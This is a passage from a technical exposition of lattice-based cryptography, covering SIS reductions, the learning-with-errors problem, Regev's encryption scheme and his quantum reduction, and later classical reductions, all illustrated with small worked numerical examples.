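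We now choose s so that the noise term is also about S/4, which makes v about S/2 long. This works as long as s is at least η, so the halving continues until S is about 1.6·√(mn)·η. For short solutions to exist, m must be about n·log₂ q, which makes √(mn) about n·√(log₂ q). Since η is only slightly larger than λₙ, the final vectors are longer than λₙ by a factor of n times some logarithms. One factor of √n comes from the number of coordinates in each noise vector, and the other from the number of vectors the solver has to combine.

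For n = 100, about 1,960 columns and a modulus of 784,000 satisfy these conditions, and the halving stops at a few thousand times λₙ. The factor was 10²⁶ with Goldreich and colleagues' parameters, and LLL guarantees a factor of about 10¹⁵.

The output can still be zero or a combination of the vectors we are keeping. Regev and Verbin show that if the noise is √2 times as wide as the smoothing parameter, the chance of this is below 90%, whatever the solver does. The reduction therefore gets a useful vector after about ten successful calls on average.

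If the solver's solutions have length up to β, the same calculation gives a factor of about β√n. Shorter solutions are harder to find, so a smaller β gives a smaller loss.

### Removing the rounding term

Because of the rounding term, q has to be about n². Gentry, Peikert and Vaikuntanathan (2008), in *How to Use a Short Basis*, eliminate this term by drawing the noise from a discrete Gaussian on the lattice itself, in which each lattice vector v has probability proportional to exp(−π‖v‖²/s²). Their algorithm can sample from this distribution using any basis whose vectors are slightly shorter than s. The distribution of the samples depends on the width s but is almost independent of which basis the algorithm used.

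The reduction writes each sampled lattice vector as a combination of basis vectors and gives the solver the coefficients modulo q. In the example lattice, with the bad basis (2, 29) and (1, 18), suppose the first three samples are

(2, 15), (−13, 11) and (0, −7).

Their coefficients are (3, −4), (−35, 57) and (1, −2). Modulo 11, these become (3, 7), (9, 2) and (1, 9), the first three columns of the toy SIS instance. The solver's answer (1, 1, −1, 0) gives

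(2, 15) + (−13, 11) − (0, −7) = (−11, 33),

and dividing by 11 leaves (−1, 3), one of the two vectors in the good basis. The division always works because the solver makes every coefficient of the sum a multiple of q, so dividing by q gives a lattice vector again.

The coefficients are almost uniform modulo q if s is at least q times the smoothing parameter. The output has length about βs√n/q, with no rounding term. The sampling algorithm requires s to be slightly larger than S, so the output is shorter than S only if q is somewhat larger than β√n. A modulus of about n is therefore enough when β is near √n.

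Gentry and colleagues describe the quantitative gain as modest, and the approximation factor stays close to n, but the smaller modulus saves space. Ignoring logarithmic factors, reducing q from n² to n at n = 100 cuts each matrix entry from 14 bits to 7 and the minimum number of columns from 1,329 to 665, so the matrix shrinks to a quarter of its size.

### How small the modulus can be

If q is no larger than β, SIS is trivial, because the vector (q, 0, …, 0) is short enough and solves every instance. Useful instances need β to be at least about √n, so it remained unclear whether SIS is hard for moduli between √n and n. Micciancio and Peikert (2013) settled nearly all of this range in *Hardness of SIS and LWE with Small Parameters*, by proving that SIS is as hard as worst-case lattice problems whenever q is at least β·n^δ, for any constant δ > 0.

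Their first proof uses a solver for modulus q to solve SIS modulo q². It splits the columns into blocks and finds, for each block, a short combination that is zero modulo q. Dividing each combination by q gives new random columns modulo q, so the solver can find a short combination of them that is zero modulo q. Combining the two stages gives a solution modulo q², but its length can be as large as β².

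More stages turn a solver for q and β into a solver for qᶜ and βᶜ. With enough stages, the ratio (q/β)ᶜ exceeds √n by enough for the theorem of Gentry and colleagues to apply. But the loss is severe, because the approximation factor for β near √n is about n^(1/2 + 1/(4δ)). This is n³ at δ = 0.1, and the exponent grows without limit as δ approaches zero.

Micciancio and Peikert avoid most of this loss in a second proof, which generates discrete Gaussian samples of decreasing width instead of vectors of decreasing length. They prove that if independent discrete Gaussian samples are multiplied by integers zᵢ with no common factor, their sum is almost exactly a discrete Gaussian on the same lattice. The samples' widths sᵢ must be large enough compared with the zᵢ and the smoothing parameter, and the sum has width √(Σ(zᵢsᵢ)²). After division by q, the sums from one round can serve as the samples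 for the next. Gentry and colleagues' reduction must build fresh samples from short vectors each round, which requires a modulus larger than n.

The resulting factor is about β√n, multiplied by ββ∞/q if that is greater than 1, where β∞ is the largest entry a solution may have. In the hash function from the previous section, a collision has entries −1, 0 and 1, so β∞ = 1 and the factor stays close to n. If we limit only the length of the solution, a single entry can be as large as β, and the factor can approach n^1.5 for β near √n.

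Micciancio and Peikert see this as the first theoretical evidence that limiting the individual entries of a solution makes SIS harder than limiting only its length. This evidence is weak on its own, since a larger factor may reflect only the method of proof, but it is consistent with practical experience. The most efficient attacks control only the length of their solutions, and the known attacks that also control the entries are much slower and need exponential memory.

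### SIS over the integers

In *Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for SIS over Integers*, Draziotis and Gkogkou (2026) remove the modulus. The entries of A are random numbers from 0 to Q − 1, and the task is to find a non-zero x with small entries for which Ax is exactly zero. In the toy matrix, (1, 1, −1, 0) is no longer a solution, since it gives (11, 0). Draziotis and Gkogkou prove that a solver for random instances can be used to solve SIVP within a factor of about n^1.5. Their paper is a March 2026 preprint with no mention of acceptance by a journal or conference.

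The proof again adds a noise term to a rounding term. Its factor is larger because Draziotis and Gkogkou use n(n + 1) columns, which makes √(mn) about n^1.5. They need enough columns for short exact solutions to exist, but the counting argument from the previous section suggests far fewer would be enough. Without a modulus there are at most (mQ)ⁿ possible sums, so two selections of columns have the same sum whenever m is larger than n·log₂(mQ). For n = 100 and Q = 10⁶, this takes about 3,200 columns instead of 10,100. With this smaller number of columns, their formula would give a factor close to n.

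Their theorem also seems to follow from the earlier ones. An exact integer solution is also a solution modulo Q, and a matrix with uniform entries from 0 to Q − 1 is an SIS matrix modulo Q. A solver for the integer problem therefore also solves SIS, with solutions of length about 2n when no entry exceeds 2. Gentry and colleagues' theorem then gives a factor of about n^1.5 if Q is slightly larger than n^1.5.

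Draziotis and Gkogkou acknowledge that exact solutions are also modular ones. They argue that a new reduction is necessary because a modular solution need not be exact, but the shorter argument never converts a modular solution into an exact one. It also avoids a restriction in their proof, which requires Q to grow with the largest entry of the given lattice basis. They treat Q as a fixed power of n, which fails for bases with very large entries.

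Removing the modulus can also make a problem easy. Draziotis and Gkogkou point out that learning with errors, the random problem in Regev's 2005 theorem, can be solved efficiently over the integers under plausible conditions on the noise.

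## The learning-with-errors problem and the encryption built on it

Learning with errors, or LWE, is the problem of solving linear equations modulo q whose right-hand sides contain small errors. Cryptographers use SIS for hash functions and signatures, and LWE for public-key encryption. Regev's *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography* (2005, last revised in 2024) introduced LWE, an encryption scheme based on it, and the theorem that connects both to worst-case lattice problems.

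LWE has three parameters: the dimension n, the modulus q and the noise rate α. The secret s is a vector of n numbers from 0 to q − 1. Each sample consists of a uniformly random vector a of the same kind and the number

b = ⟨a, s⟩ + e modulo q.

The error e is Gaussian noise of width αq, rounded to a whole number. In search LWE, you get as many samples as you ask for and have to find s. In decision LWE, you get pairs (a, b) and have to decide whether they are LWE samples or whether every b is uniformly random. Anyone who can find s can also solve the decision problem, by checking whether each b is close to ⟨a, s⟩.

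The running example has n = 2, q = 17 and the secret (3, 5). Its errors are limited to −1, 0 or 1 to keep the numbers small.

| a | ⟨a, s⟩ modulo 17 | Error | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 7) | 13 | +1 | 14 |
| (10, 2) | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| (6, 11) | 5 | +1 | 6 |

An attacker sees only the first and last columns.

### Why errors defeat elimination

Without errors, two samples would be enough to find the secret. Eliminating s₂ from the first two equations gives s₁ = 6b₁ − 4b₂ modulo 17. The exact values 13 and 6 give 54, which is 3 modulo 17, the correct answer. The values 14 and 5 from the table give 64, which is 13 modulo 17. The formula multiplies the errors by 6 and −4, so errors of +1 and −1 change the answer by 10. Similarly, s₂ comes out as 14 instead of 5.

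In higher dimensions the damage is much worse, because elimination combines about n equations and multiplies their errors by numbers of every size up to q/2. Regev works out the effect for q = 2, where each equation is either right or wrong. Suppose n = 100 and one equation in ten is wrong. Elimination typically adds up about 50 equations to isolate one bit of the secret, and the resulting guess is right 50.0007% of the time. You would have to repeat the procedure billions of times, with fresh equations, to tell which value comes up more often. The number of repetitions grows exponentially with n.

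The samples still determine the secret. In the example, nine of the 289 possible secrets fit the first two samples with errors of −1, 0 or 1. Each further sample rules out each remaining wrong secret with probability 14/17, so after three more samples the chance that any wrong secret still fits is below 5%. In general, a number of samples proportional to n is enough to determine the secret, but checking every candidate takes qⁿ steps.

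Blum, Kalai and Wasserman invented a cleverer method for q = 2. It collects a huge number of samples and searches them for small groups whose vectors cancel in all positions but one. Adding up a small group increases the error much less than elimination does. For LWE with q a fixed power of n, the method still needs exponentially many samples, as Regev explains in his survey *The Learning with Errors Problem*.

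### Decoding and nearest lattice points

LWE is also the problem of decoding a random linear code. Such a code encodes a message s of n entries as m inner products ⟨aᵢ, s⟩ with random vectors aᵢ, where m is larger than n. The receiver uses the redundancy to recover s even if the channel changes some of the numbers.

If the channel's errors have width 20, an error is zero with probability about 1/20, so about 95% of the numbers arrive wrong, though most are only slightly off. The true message is still distinguishable because it matches the received numbers exactly in about one position in 20, compared with one in q for any other message. When q = 2, the problem is to decode random binary codes. Regev counts the long history of this decoding problem as evidence that LWE is hard, because progress on decoding these codes would probably be a breakthrough in coding theory.

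LWE can be seen as a lattice problem. For fixed vectors a₁, …, aₘ, the whole-number vectors that equal (⟨a₁, s⟩, …, ⟨aₘ, s⟩) modulo q for some s form an m-dimensional lattice. The right-hand sides (b₁, …, bₘ) are a target point close to this lattice, and the errors are the target's displacement from a lattice point. Solving LWE means finding the lattice point nearest to the target, given a promise that the target is unusually close to the lattice. Cryptographers call this bounded distance decoding. The promise only helps if there are more samples than unknowns. With just the first two samples of the example, every whole-number point belongs to the lattice, so the target is itself a lattice point.

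SIS asks for short whole-number combinations of the same kind of random vectors, and a SIS solver can solve decision LWE. In the example,

−2·(4, 7) − (10, 2) + 3·(6, 11) = (0, 17),

which is zero modulo 17. Applying the same coefficients to the right-hand sides gives −28 − 5 + 18 = −15, or 2 modulo 17. The secret has dropped out, and the 2 is a combination of the errors alone: −2·1 − (−1) + 3·1. If the b's were random, the result could be anything from 0 to 16 with equal probability. With a large modulus and a short solution, a few such results are enough to distinguish LWE samples from random pairs.

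### Changing the secret

A random self-reduction rules out the possibility that LWE is easy for some secrets and hard for others, which would matter to a user who happened to draw an easy one. The reduction chooses a random vector t and replaces each sample (a, b) for the secret s with (a, b + ⟨a, t⟩). Since ⟨a, s⟩ + ⟨a, t⟩ = ⟨a, s + t⟩, the result is a sample for the secret s + t with the same error.

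With t = (1, 1), the inner products of t with the first two vectors are 11 and 12. Adding them to 14 and 5 gives 8 and 0 modulo 17. The new samples (4, 7; 8) and (10, 2; 0) are valid for the secret (4, 6), because the exact inner products with that secret are 7 and 1 modulo 17, so the errors are still +1 and −1. If a solver returns (4, 6), subtracting t gives the original secret (3, 5).

If t is uniformly random, then so is s + t for any secret s, so the solver can't do worse on your secret than on an average one. As with the discrete logarithm, a solver that succeeds only occasionally is enough, because you can try again with a fresh t. You can recognise a correct answer because it leaves small errors in all the samples.

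The same method works for decision LWE, since adding ⟨a, t⟩ to a random b leaves it random. But a decision solver returns only yes or no, which can't be checked, so Regev's proof compares how often the solver outputs yes on the shifted samples and on pairs known to be random. If the two rates differ noticeably for some t, the input consists of LWE samples.

LWE is just as hard when the entries of the secret are drawn from the error distribution instead of uniformly at random. Regev describes a proof of this by Applebaum, Cash, Peikert and Sahai, which makes the first n errors the new secret. In the example, the first two equations express s₁ and s₂ in terms of their errors e₁ and e₂. Substituting this into the third equation gives the sample (5, 11; 12) for the secret (e₁, e₂) = (1, −1), because 5 − 11 is 11 modulo 17 and the third error adds 1. Anyone who finds e₁ and e₂ can subtract them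 from the first two equations and solve for s by elimination.

### From distinguishing to finding

A solver for decision LWE can be used to solve search LWE by finding the secret vector one entry at a time, even though decision LWE requires only a one-bit answer.

To test the guess that s₁ = k, we pick a random number r for each sample, add r to the first entry of a, and add r·k to b. If the guess is right, both sides of the equation increase by r·s₁, so the result is another valid sample. For example, with r = 2 and the correct guess k = 3, the sample (4, 7; 14) becomes (6, 7; 3), since 14 + 6 is 3 modulo 17. The exact value for (6, 7) is 2, so the error is still +1.

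If the guess is wrong, the error changes by r·(k − s₁). With k = 4 and r = 2, the sample becomes (6, 7; 5), whose error is 3. As r runs from 0 to 16, r·(k − s₁) takes each of those values once, so a random r makes b completely random. The decision solver outputs "LWE" for the right guess and "random" for every wrong one. Finding s₁ takes at most 17 tests, and finding the whole secret takes at most 34.

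This proof has two conditions on q:

- It must be prime. If q were 16 and the guess were wrong by 8, r·8 would always be 0 or 8 modulo 16. The resulting b would be neither a valid LWE value nor uniformly random, and nobody could predict the solver's answer.
- It must be at most a fixed power of n, because the procedure tries up to q values for each entry.

Later proofs relax both conditions. For q = 2ᵏ, Micciancio and Peikert recover each entry bit by bit, starting with the last bit, so the running time grows with k instead of 2ᵏ.

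A weak decision solver makes the procedure slow. If the solver answers "LWE" only ε more often on one kind of input than on the other, each test needs about 1/ε² runs to detect the difference. According to *Lattices, Learning with Errors and Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the total number of runs is about nq/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. With n = 100, q = 10,007 and ε = 1%, that is about ten billion runs. The number of runs still grows only as a fixed power of n if 1/ε does, so search LWE and decision LWE are equally hard in the theoretical sense.

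### The same reductions for an easy problem

These self-reductions randomise the secret, but by themselves they don't relate LWE to problems on arbitrary lattices or show that LWE is hard. Both work for any error distribution, including one in which every error is zero, and in that case Gaussian elimination solves both search and decision efficiently.

Small errors can be almost as bad as none. If the errors are always −1, 0 or 1, as in the example, then y = b − ⟨a, s⟩ satisfies

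(y + 1)·y·(y − 1) = 0

modulo q. This equation is exactly true, with no error left in it. Arora and Ge's attack multiplies it out and treats every product of secret entries, such as s₁²s₂, as a separate unknown. The equations are then linear in the new unknowns. For n = 100 there are 176,850 of these, so with enough samples ordinary elimination finds the secret after all.

Wider errors require more factors in the product, which steeply increases the number of unknowns. The lecture notes estimate that the attack stops being useful when the errors are about √n wide, and they remark that Regev's worst-case theorem starts to apply at about the same width.

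Re-randomisation compares the hardness of different secrets only for a fixed choice of n, q and α, just as the discrete logarithm reduction works only within one group. The evidence that wide enough errors make LWE hard has to come from a reduction that starts with an arbitrary lattice, and Regev's theorem provides one.

### Encrypting one bit

In Regev's encryption scheme, the private key is a random secret s and the public key is m LWE samples for s. To encrypt a bit, the sender adds up a random subset of the samples to get a single pair (a, b). If the bit is 1, the sender also adds half of q, rounded down, to b. The receiver computes b − ⟨a, s⟩ modulo q and decrypts the bit as 0 if the result is closer to 0 than to q/2, and as 1 otherwise.

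Suppose the public key consists of the three samples in the table and the sender picks the first and third. Their sum is (10, 1; 3). The sender encrypts 0 as this sum and encrypts 1 as (10, 1; 11), adding 8 to the last entry because half of 17 rounds down to 8. The receiver computes ⟨(10, 1), (3, 5)⟩ = 35, which is 1 modulo 17, and subtracts it from the last entry. The result is 2 for an encryption of 0 and 10 for an encryption of 1. Without errors, the results would be 0 and 8. The difference of 2 is the sum of the two samples' errors.

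Decryption works as long as the errors in the chosen subset add up to less than about q/4 in absolute value. The three errors in the example can never add up to more than 3, so decryption always works there. In general, errors partly cancel, and the sum of up to m of them has a width of at most √m·αq. This width must be well below q/4. The modulus q cancels from the comparison, so α must be well below 1/√m.

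Regev proposes a prime q between n² and 2n², slightly more than n·log₂ q samples, and α = 1/(√n·log² n). For n = 100, suitable values are q = 10,007 and 1,477 samples. With logarithms to base 2, the errors then have a width of about 23, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 9. Even if the sender adds all 1,477 samples, the total error has a standard deviation of about 350, well below the limit of about 2,500. The chance of a decryption failure is below one in a trillion.

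### Why an attacker would solve decision LWE

If an attacker who sees only the public key and a ciphertext can guess the encrypted bit correctly noticeably more than half the time, that attacker can be used to solve decision-LWE. The solver gives the attacker the pairs to be classified as a public key, encrypts random bits with them, and counts the attacker's correct guesses.

If the pairs are LWE samples, the attacker faces the real scheme and does better than chance. If they are random, the ciphertext contains almost no information about the bit. In the example with n = 100, there are 2¹⁴⁷⁷ subsets of the samples but only about 2¹³⁴² possible pairs (a, b). The sum of a random subset is therefore almost uniformly random, within about 2⁻⁶⁷ on average, and adding q/2 to its last entry doesn't change that. No attacker can then do noticeably better than chance, even with unlimited computing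 time, so the attacker's success rate shows whether the pairs were LWE samples or random.

The second half of this argument fails for the toy key because it has only three samples, so an eavesdropper can try all eight subsets. The key would need at least thirteen samples for the subsets to outnumber the 17³ possible pairs, but thirteen errors can add up to far more than 17/4. A secure scheme needs a modulus large enough that the sum of many errors stays below a quarter of it.

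The proof covers an attacker who can encrypt messages but can't have ciphertexts decrypted. An attacker who can have chosen ciphertexts decrypted learns the key quickly. If the attacker submits a pair (a, b) with a = (1, 0, …, 0), the receiver computes b − s₁, and the values of b at which the decrypted bit changes reveal s₁. Later LWE schemes resist both kinds of attack.

Regev's scheme has large keys and ciphertexts. For n = 100, the public key takes about 260 kilobytes, and each bit of the message becomes 1,414 bits when encrypted. The keys are still much smaller than those of earlier lattice cryptosystems, which needed about n⁴ bits where Regev's needs about n², ignoring logarithmic factors. Most of the key consists of the vectors a, which are random and independent of the secret. If all users share one trusted set of these vectors, each public key contains only the b's and shrinks to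 2.6 kilobytes. Later schemes save more space by using structured lattices.

An efficient attack on the encryption thus gives a decision-LWE solver that works for a non-negligible share of secrets. Re-randomising the secret extends this solver to every secret, and guessing the secret's entries one at a time turns it into a search-LWE solver. Regev's worst-case theorem then turns the search-LWE solver into a quantum algorithm that solves SIVP and GapSVP on every lattice to within a factor of about n^1.5.

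## Regev's reduction from worst-case lattice problems to learning with errors

Regev's theorem applies to any dimension n, modulus q and noise rate α between 0 and 1 for which αq exceeds 2√n. If an efficient algorithm solves search LWE with these parameters, an efficient quantum algorithm solves GapSVP and SIVP on every n-dimensional lattice to within a factor of about n/α, ignoring logarithmic factors.

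For n = 100, the error width αq must therefore exceed 20, and the width of about 23 in Regev's encryption scheme is just enough. The LWE solver may be classical or quantum. The modulus doesn't have to be prime here, since that condition came from turning a decision solver into a search solver.

A smaller α gives a larger factor n/α and so a weaker guarantee, which is consistent with LWE getting easier as the errors shrink. For n = 100, the factor is about 44,000 with the encryption scheme's α of 1/441, and a million with α = 1/10,000. If α were exponentially small, the factor would be exponentially large. LLL already achieves factors of that size, so the theorem would give no guarantee of hardness.

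### A loop that shortens Gaussian samples

The proof aims to produce discrete Gaussian samples from the lattice with a small width r. Samples of width r have length about 0.4r√n, so if r is small and you have enough samples, n of them will be short and linearly independent, which solves SIVP. Regev also uses such samples to solve GapSVP, by a standard reduction.

1. Start with very wide samples. LLL produces a basis whose vectors are at most about 2ⁿ times as long as λₙ. Draw ordinary Gaussian noise that is wider by another factor of 2ⁿ, and use the basis to round it to a lattice point. The rounding is negligible compared with the width.
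2. Use the samples and the LWE solver to find the nearest point of the dual lattice for any target within a distance of about αq/r from it. This half is classical.
3. Use that ability to produce new samples from the original lattice, with width r√n/(αq). This half is quantum.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new samples.

Since αq is greater than 2√n, each round at least halves the width. With the encryption parameters for n = 100, each round multiplies the width by about 0.44. Regev allows 3n rounds, which is 300 here.

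Each round has to produce as many samples as it uses. If it produced only half as many, the reduction would have to start with 2³⁰⁰ samples to have one left after 300 rounds. It avoids this by reusing the same old samples to produce each new one.

### The classical half

Suppose the target x lies near the dual vector w, so that x = w + δ for some small offset δ. For a lattice sample y,

⟨x, y⟩ = ⟨w, y⟩ + ⟨δ, y⟩.

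The first term is an integer because w is in the dual lattice, and the second is a small error. In the resulting LWE sample, the vector a consists of the coefficients of y in the lattice basis, reduced modulo q. The secret consists of the coefficients of w in the dual basis.

The example lattice has the basis (2, 1) and (−1, 3), and its dual has the basis (3/7, 1/7) and (−1/7, 2/7). The example uses q = 17 and the target x = (0.63, 1.90).

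| Lattice sample y | Coefficients modulo 17 | ⟨x, y⟩ | Modulo 17, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 25) | (4, 7) | 48.13 | 14 |
| (−16, −1) | (10, 2) | −11.98 | 5 |
| (18, −12) | (6, 11) | −11.46 | 6 |

These are the three LWE samples from the previous section, whose secret was (3, 5). If the solver returns (3, 5), the corresponding dual vector is 3·(3/7, 1/7) + 5·(−1/7, 2/7) = (4/7, 13/7), or about (0.57, 1.86), which is 0.07 from the target. No other dual vector can be as close, because any two dual vectors are at least 0.319 apart.

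The errors in this example come from the target's offset δ from the dual lattice. If the target were a dual lattice vector, the equations would be exact and Gaussian elimination would solve them. Because the samples are Gaussian, the errors are nearly Gaussian, with width r‖δ‖. The solver works for errors of width up to αq, so the target may be up to αq/r away from the dual lattice.

The proof has to deal with three complications:

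- The vectors a must be almost uniform, or the solver's success rate is unknown. This holds if r is at least √2·q times the smoothing parameter η.
- A target closer than αq/r gives errors that are too small, and the solver might work only for errors of the stated width. The reduction adds extra noise to the equations. It doesn't know how much is missing, so it tries several amounts and checks the answers.
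- The solver finds the coefficients of w only modulo q. Subtracting the dual vector with those coefficients from x leaves a point near q times some dual vector. Dividing by q gives a new target that is q times closer to the dual lattice. After about n repetitions, simple rounding finds the nearest point, and you can work backwards to w.

Without an LWE solver, the samples are enough to handle a target x within about 1/r of the dual lattice. The average of cos(2π⟨x, y⟩) over the samples y is 1 when x is a dual vector and falls as x moves away, so you can adjust x step by step to increase it. When x is much farther than 1/r from the dual lattice, the average is too close to zero to measure. The LWE solver extends the range by a factor of αq.

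### The quantum half

A quantum computer's memory can be in a superposition of many values, each with a weight called an amplitude. Measuring the memory returns one of the values, with probability proportional to the square of its amplitude.

The numbers 0 to 14, arranged in a circle so that 14 is next to 0, give a small example of how the quantum half of the reduction works. The multiples of 3 stand for the lattice and the multiples of 5 for its dual. The product of a multiple of 3 and a multiple of 5 is always a multiple of 15, just as the inner product of a lattice vector and a dual vector is always a whole number.

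The first register, or section of memory, starts in an equal superposition of 0, 5 and 10. The second starts in a superposition of −1, 0 and 1 with amplitudes in the ratio 1 : 2 : 1, a rough bell curve. Adding the first register to the second puts the memory in a superposition of nine pairs, such as (5, 4), (5, 5), (5, 6) and (10, 9).

The next step is to reset the first register to zero. Quantum operations have to be reversible, and resetting a register normally isn't, because it erases the contents. Here the contents can be recovered from the second register. In the pair (5, 6), 5 is the lattice point nearest to 6, so the computer can work out the 5 from the 6 and subtract it, leaving (0, 6). To reverse this, it works out the 5 again and adds it back.

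The second register now has amplitudes that repeat every five positions. The quantum Fourier transform turns this into a superposition of multiples of 3. Measuring it usually gives a short one: 0 with probability 53%, 3 or −3 with probability 46%, and 6 or −6 with probability 1%.

If the computer skips the reset, the result is a multiple of 3 only a third of the time, as it would be for a random number. The 0, 5 or 10 left in the first register prevents the amplitudes of the three bell curves from combining.

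With no noise, the five multiples of 3 would be equally likely. A wider bell curve of noise produces shorter lattice vectors but also makes the reset harder. If the noise could be as large as 3, the number 8 could come from either 5 or 10, so the computer couldn't tell which one to subtract.

In the real reduction, the procedure from the classical half performs the reset by finding the nearest dual vector to every point in the superposition. The procedure can handle distances up to αq/r, and noise of width w in n dimensions has length up to about w√n, so the widest usable noise has w = αq/(r√n). The Fourier transform turns this noise into lattice samples of width 1/w = r√n/(αq).

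This is also where the condition αq > 2√n comes from. Without the LWE solver, the quantum half would produce samples √n times wider than the old ones. The solver reduces this width by a factor of αq, so the new samples are narrower than the old ones only if αq is larger than √n.

The loop stops when r reaches about √2·qη, because below that the vectors a are no longer uniform. The last round outputs samples of width √2·qη·√n/(αq) = √(2n)·η/α, which does not depend on the modulus q. These samples have length about 0.56·nη/α, and η is only slightly larger than λₙ, which gives the theorem's factor of n/α. With the encryption parameters for n = 100, the vectors are at most about 150,000 times as long as λₙ, which is far better than LLL's guarantee.

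### Why a classical computer gets stuck

Regev considers a solver that finds the nearest lattice point to any point within λ₁/n¹⁰ of a lattice. He sees no way for a classical computer to use it, even though it seems very powerful and the best known algorithms for the task take exponential time.

Producing inputs for the solver is difficult because a random point in space is almost never close enough to the lattice. The only apparent way to get a close enough point is to choose a lattice point y and add a little noise, but then the solver returns the y you already knew. This is still useful on a quantum computer, because being able to recover y from the noisy point makes it possible to erase y.

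The previous section showed how to solve decision LWE with a SIS solver. The quantum half of Regev's reduction goes in the other direction, using an LWE solver to find short vectors. *The Quantum Decoding Problem* (2025) notes that this is unusual, because the solver works where there is at most one solution, while there are exponentially many of the short vectors it helps to find.

### What the quantum step costs

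Regev's encryption scheme is classical, but the theorem turns even a classical attack on it into a quantum algorithm for lattice problems. The guarantee therefore depends on there being no efficient quantum algorithm for SIVP or GapSVP with a factor of about n^1.5. Regev guessed that none exists. Peikert (2008), in *Public-Key Cryptosystems from the Worst-Case Shortest Vector Problem*, thought it might be too early to have much confidence in such conjectures.

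Regev's use of a quantum reduction matters little for a scheme that has to withstand quantum attackers. Even a classical reduction would turn a quantum attack into a quantum algorithm for lattice problems, so the designer would still have to assume that these problems are hard for quantum computers. A classical reduction would help if researchers found a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems before anyone could build a large quantum computer. Regev's theorem would then give no security guarantee, but a classical reduction could still rule out attacks by ordinary computers.

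Researchers can also use the theorem to look for quantum lattice algorithms. In April 2024, Chen claimed a quantum algorithm for LWE with certain parameters, which would yield quantum algorithms for GapSVP and SIVP with approximation factors of about n^4.5. He withdrew the claim later that month, after two researchers independently found an error in one step, according to *Beyond LWE* (Fernandez, 2026).

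### Peikert's classical reduction

Peikert found a classical use for a bounded-distance decoding solver, even when its inputs are made by adding a small random error to a lattice point that is already known. If the lattice has a nonzero vector that is short relative to the error, the solver cannot reliably recover the known point, because other lattice points could have produced the same input. If the lattice's minimum distance is large enough, the solver does recover it, so repeated trials distinguish the two cases and solve GapSVP.

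Suppose the lattice is the set of multiples of a whole number k. You pick a multiple of k, add a random whole number from −5 to 5, give the solver the sum, and ask which multiple you picked. If k = 100 and the sum is 303, you must have picked 300. If k = 2, you could have picked 298, 300, 302, 304, 306 or 308, all equally likely, so no solver can be right more than one time in six. A solver that keeps finding the multiple you picked shows that the lattice points are far apart.

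Peikert solves GapSVP using the classical half of Regev's proof, with the lattice and its dual exchanged. He picks a point v of the given lattice, adds noise, and uses Gaussian samples from the dual lattice to turn the noisy point into LWE samples.

- If λ₁ is large, the LWE samples have the right distribution, so the solver works and leads back to v.
- If λ₁ is small, there is a short lattice vector u, and the noisy point could have come from v + u almost as easily as from v. The solver must then fail noticeably often.

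When λ₁ is small, the vectors a may be far from uniform, so the solver's behavior is not guaranteed. The reduction still works because no solver can reliably return v from an input that doesn't contain enough information to determine it. Ajtai's proof uses the same kind of secrecy to stop a solver from forcing the reduction to produce useless vectors.

The reduction takes its dual samples from the algorithm of Gentry and colleagues, which needs a basis of the dual. LLL can provide one, but the basis vectors may be exponentially longer than necessary, so the samples are exponentially long too. The errors in the LWE samples are inner products of these long vectors with the noise. The noise has to be wide enough to hide a short vector, so it can't be reduced. The errors are therefore exponentially large, and q has to be even larger. Peikert's theorem requires q to be at least 2ⁿ.

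Regev's loop doesn't have this problem because it starts with exponentially long samples and shortens them each round. Peikert's reduction has only one round, and it outputs a yes or no, which another round could not use as input.

The approximation factor depends on the noise in much the same way as in Regev's theorem, but a modulus of q = 2ⁿ makes encryption inefficient. Peikert's public keys grow like n²·(log₂ q)², which is n⁴ for this modulus. For n = 100, this is about 12 megabytes, ignoring constant factors, compared with 260 kilobytes for Regev's scheme. The conversion from a decision solver to a search solver also fails for such a large modulus, so Peikert designed new encryption schemes that rely directly on search LWE.

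Peikert's reduction also works with a modulus only slightly larger than √n if the GapSVP instance comes with a much better basis than LLL would find, because the samples are then short from the start. This modified GapSVP can't be harder than the standard version, since the solver is also given the better basis, but the best known algorithms for it still take exponential time. In *Classical Hardness of Learning with Errors* (2013), Brakerski, Langlois and colleagues call the hardness of the modified problem "arguably as debatable" as that of LWE itself. If they are right, a reduction from the modified problem does little to support the hardness of LWE.

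A reduction can also run longer to find a better basis. *Lattice Problems Beyond Polynomial Time* (2022) gives a classical reduction from bounded distance decoding that runs in time 2^(cβ), for a constant c, and requires a modulus q of at least β^(n/β). For n = 300, the modulus must be at least 2¹⁵⁰ when β = 2, the smallest allowed value, but only a million when β = 100. If β is a small fixed fraction of n, the modulus grows only as a power of n, but the running time is exponential in n. The reduction is then useful only under the stronger assumption that the lattice problem takes even longer to solve.

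### A smaller modulus in a larger dimension

Brakerski and colleagues give a classical reduction from standard GapSVP to LWE with a modulus that is a fixed power of n. They start from Peikert's theorem with q = 2ᵏ for lattices of dimension k and convert the resulting LWE problem into one with a small modulus.

The obvious way to shrink the modulus of a sample is to divide the sample and the modulus by the same number and round. With q = 1,000, a = (437, 812, 256) and the secret (1, 0, 1), the inner product is 693, and an error of 4 gives b = 697. Dividing by ten and rounding reduces the modulus to 100 and gives a = (44, 81, 26) and b = 70. The new inner product is 44 + 26 = 70, so this is still a valid sample, with an error of 0.

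The method fails with the secret (321, 540, 876). The exact inner product is 13 modulo 1,000, so an error of 4 gives b = 17, which becomes 2 after division and rounding. But the inner product of (44, 81, 26) with the secret is 40 modulo 100, so the error has grown to 38, which is too large for the sample to be useful. The secret's entries multiply the rounding errors, so rounding works only if those entries are small.

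The first step is therefore to replace an arbitrary secret with one whose entries are all 0 or 1. A secret with k entries modulo q carries k·log₂ q bits, so the new secret needs about that many entries. Goldwasser and colleagues had already proved a theorem of this kind, but they hid the conversion's imperfections with a large amount of fresh noise. The noise had to grow with the running time of the LWE solver, and the modulus had to grow with the noise, so no modulus that was a fixed power of n was large enough for every efficient solver.

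Brakerski and colleagues avoid the extra noise by proving that LWE stays hard even if the solver is also told one chosen combination of the errors. Ordinary rounding would leave traces in the distribution of the samples, so they use a randomised version instead.

With q = 2ᵏ, the dimension grows from k to k·log₂ q, which is k², so LWE in dimension n is at least as hard as GapSVP on lattices of dimension about √n. To base the encryption on 100-dimensional lattices, you would need LWE in dimension 10,000, where a public key with Regev's parameters takes about 9 gigabytes. For LWE in dimension 1,024, the reduction guarantees only that it is at least as hard as GapSVP on lattices of dimension 32, whose shortest vectors are easy to find.

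| Theorem | Reduction | Worst-case problem | Lattice dimension for LWE in dimension n | Modulus q |
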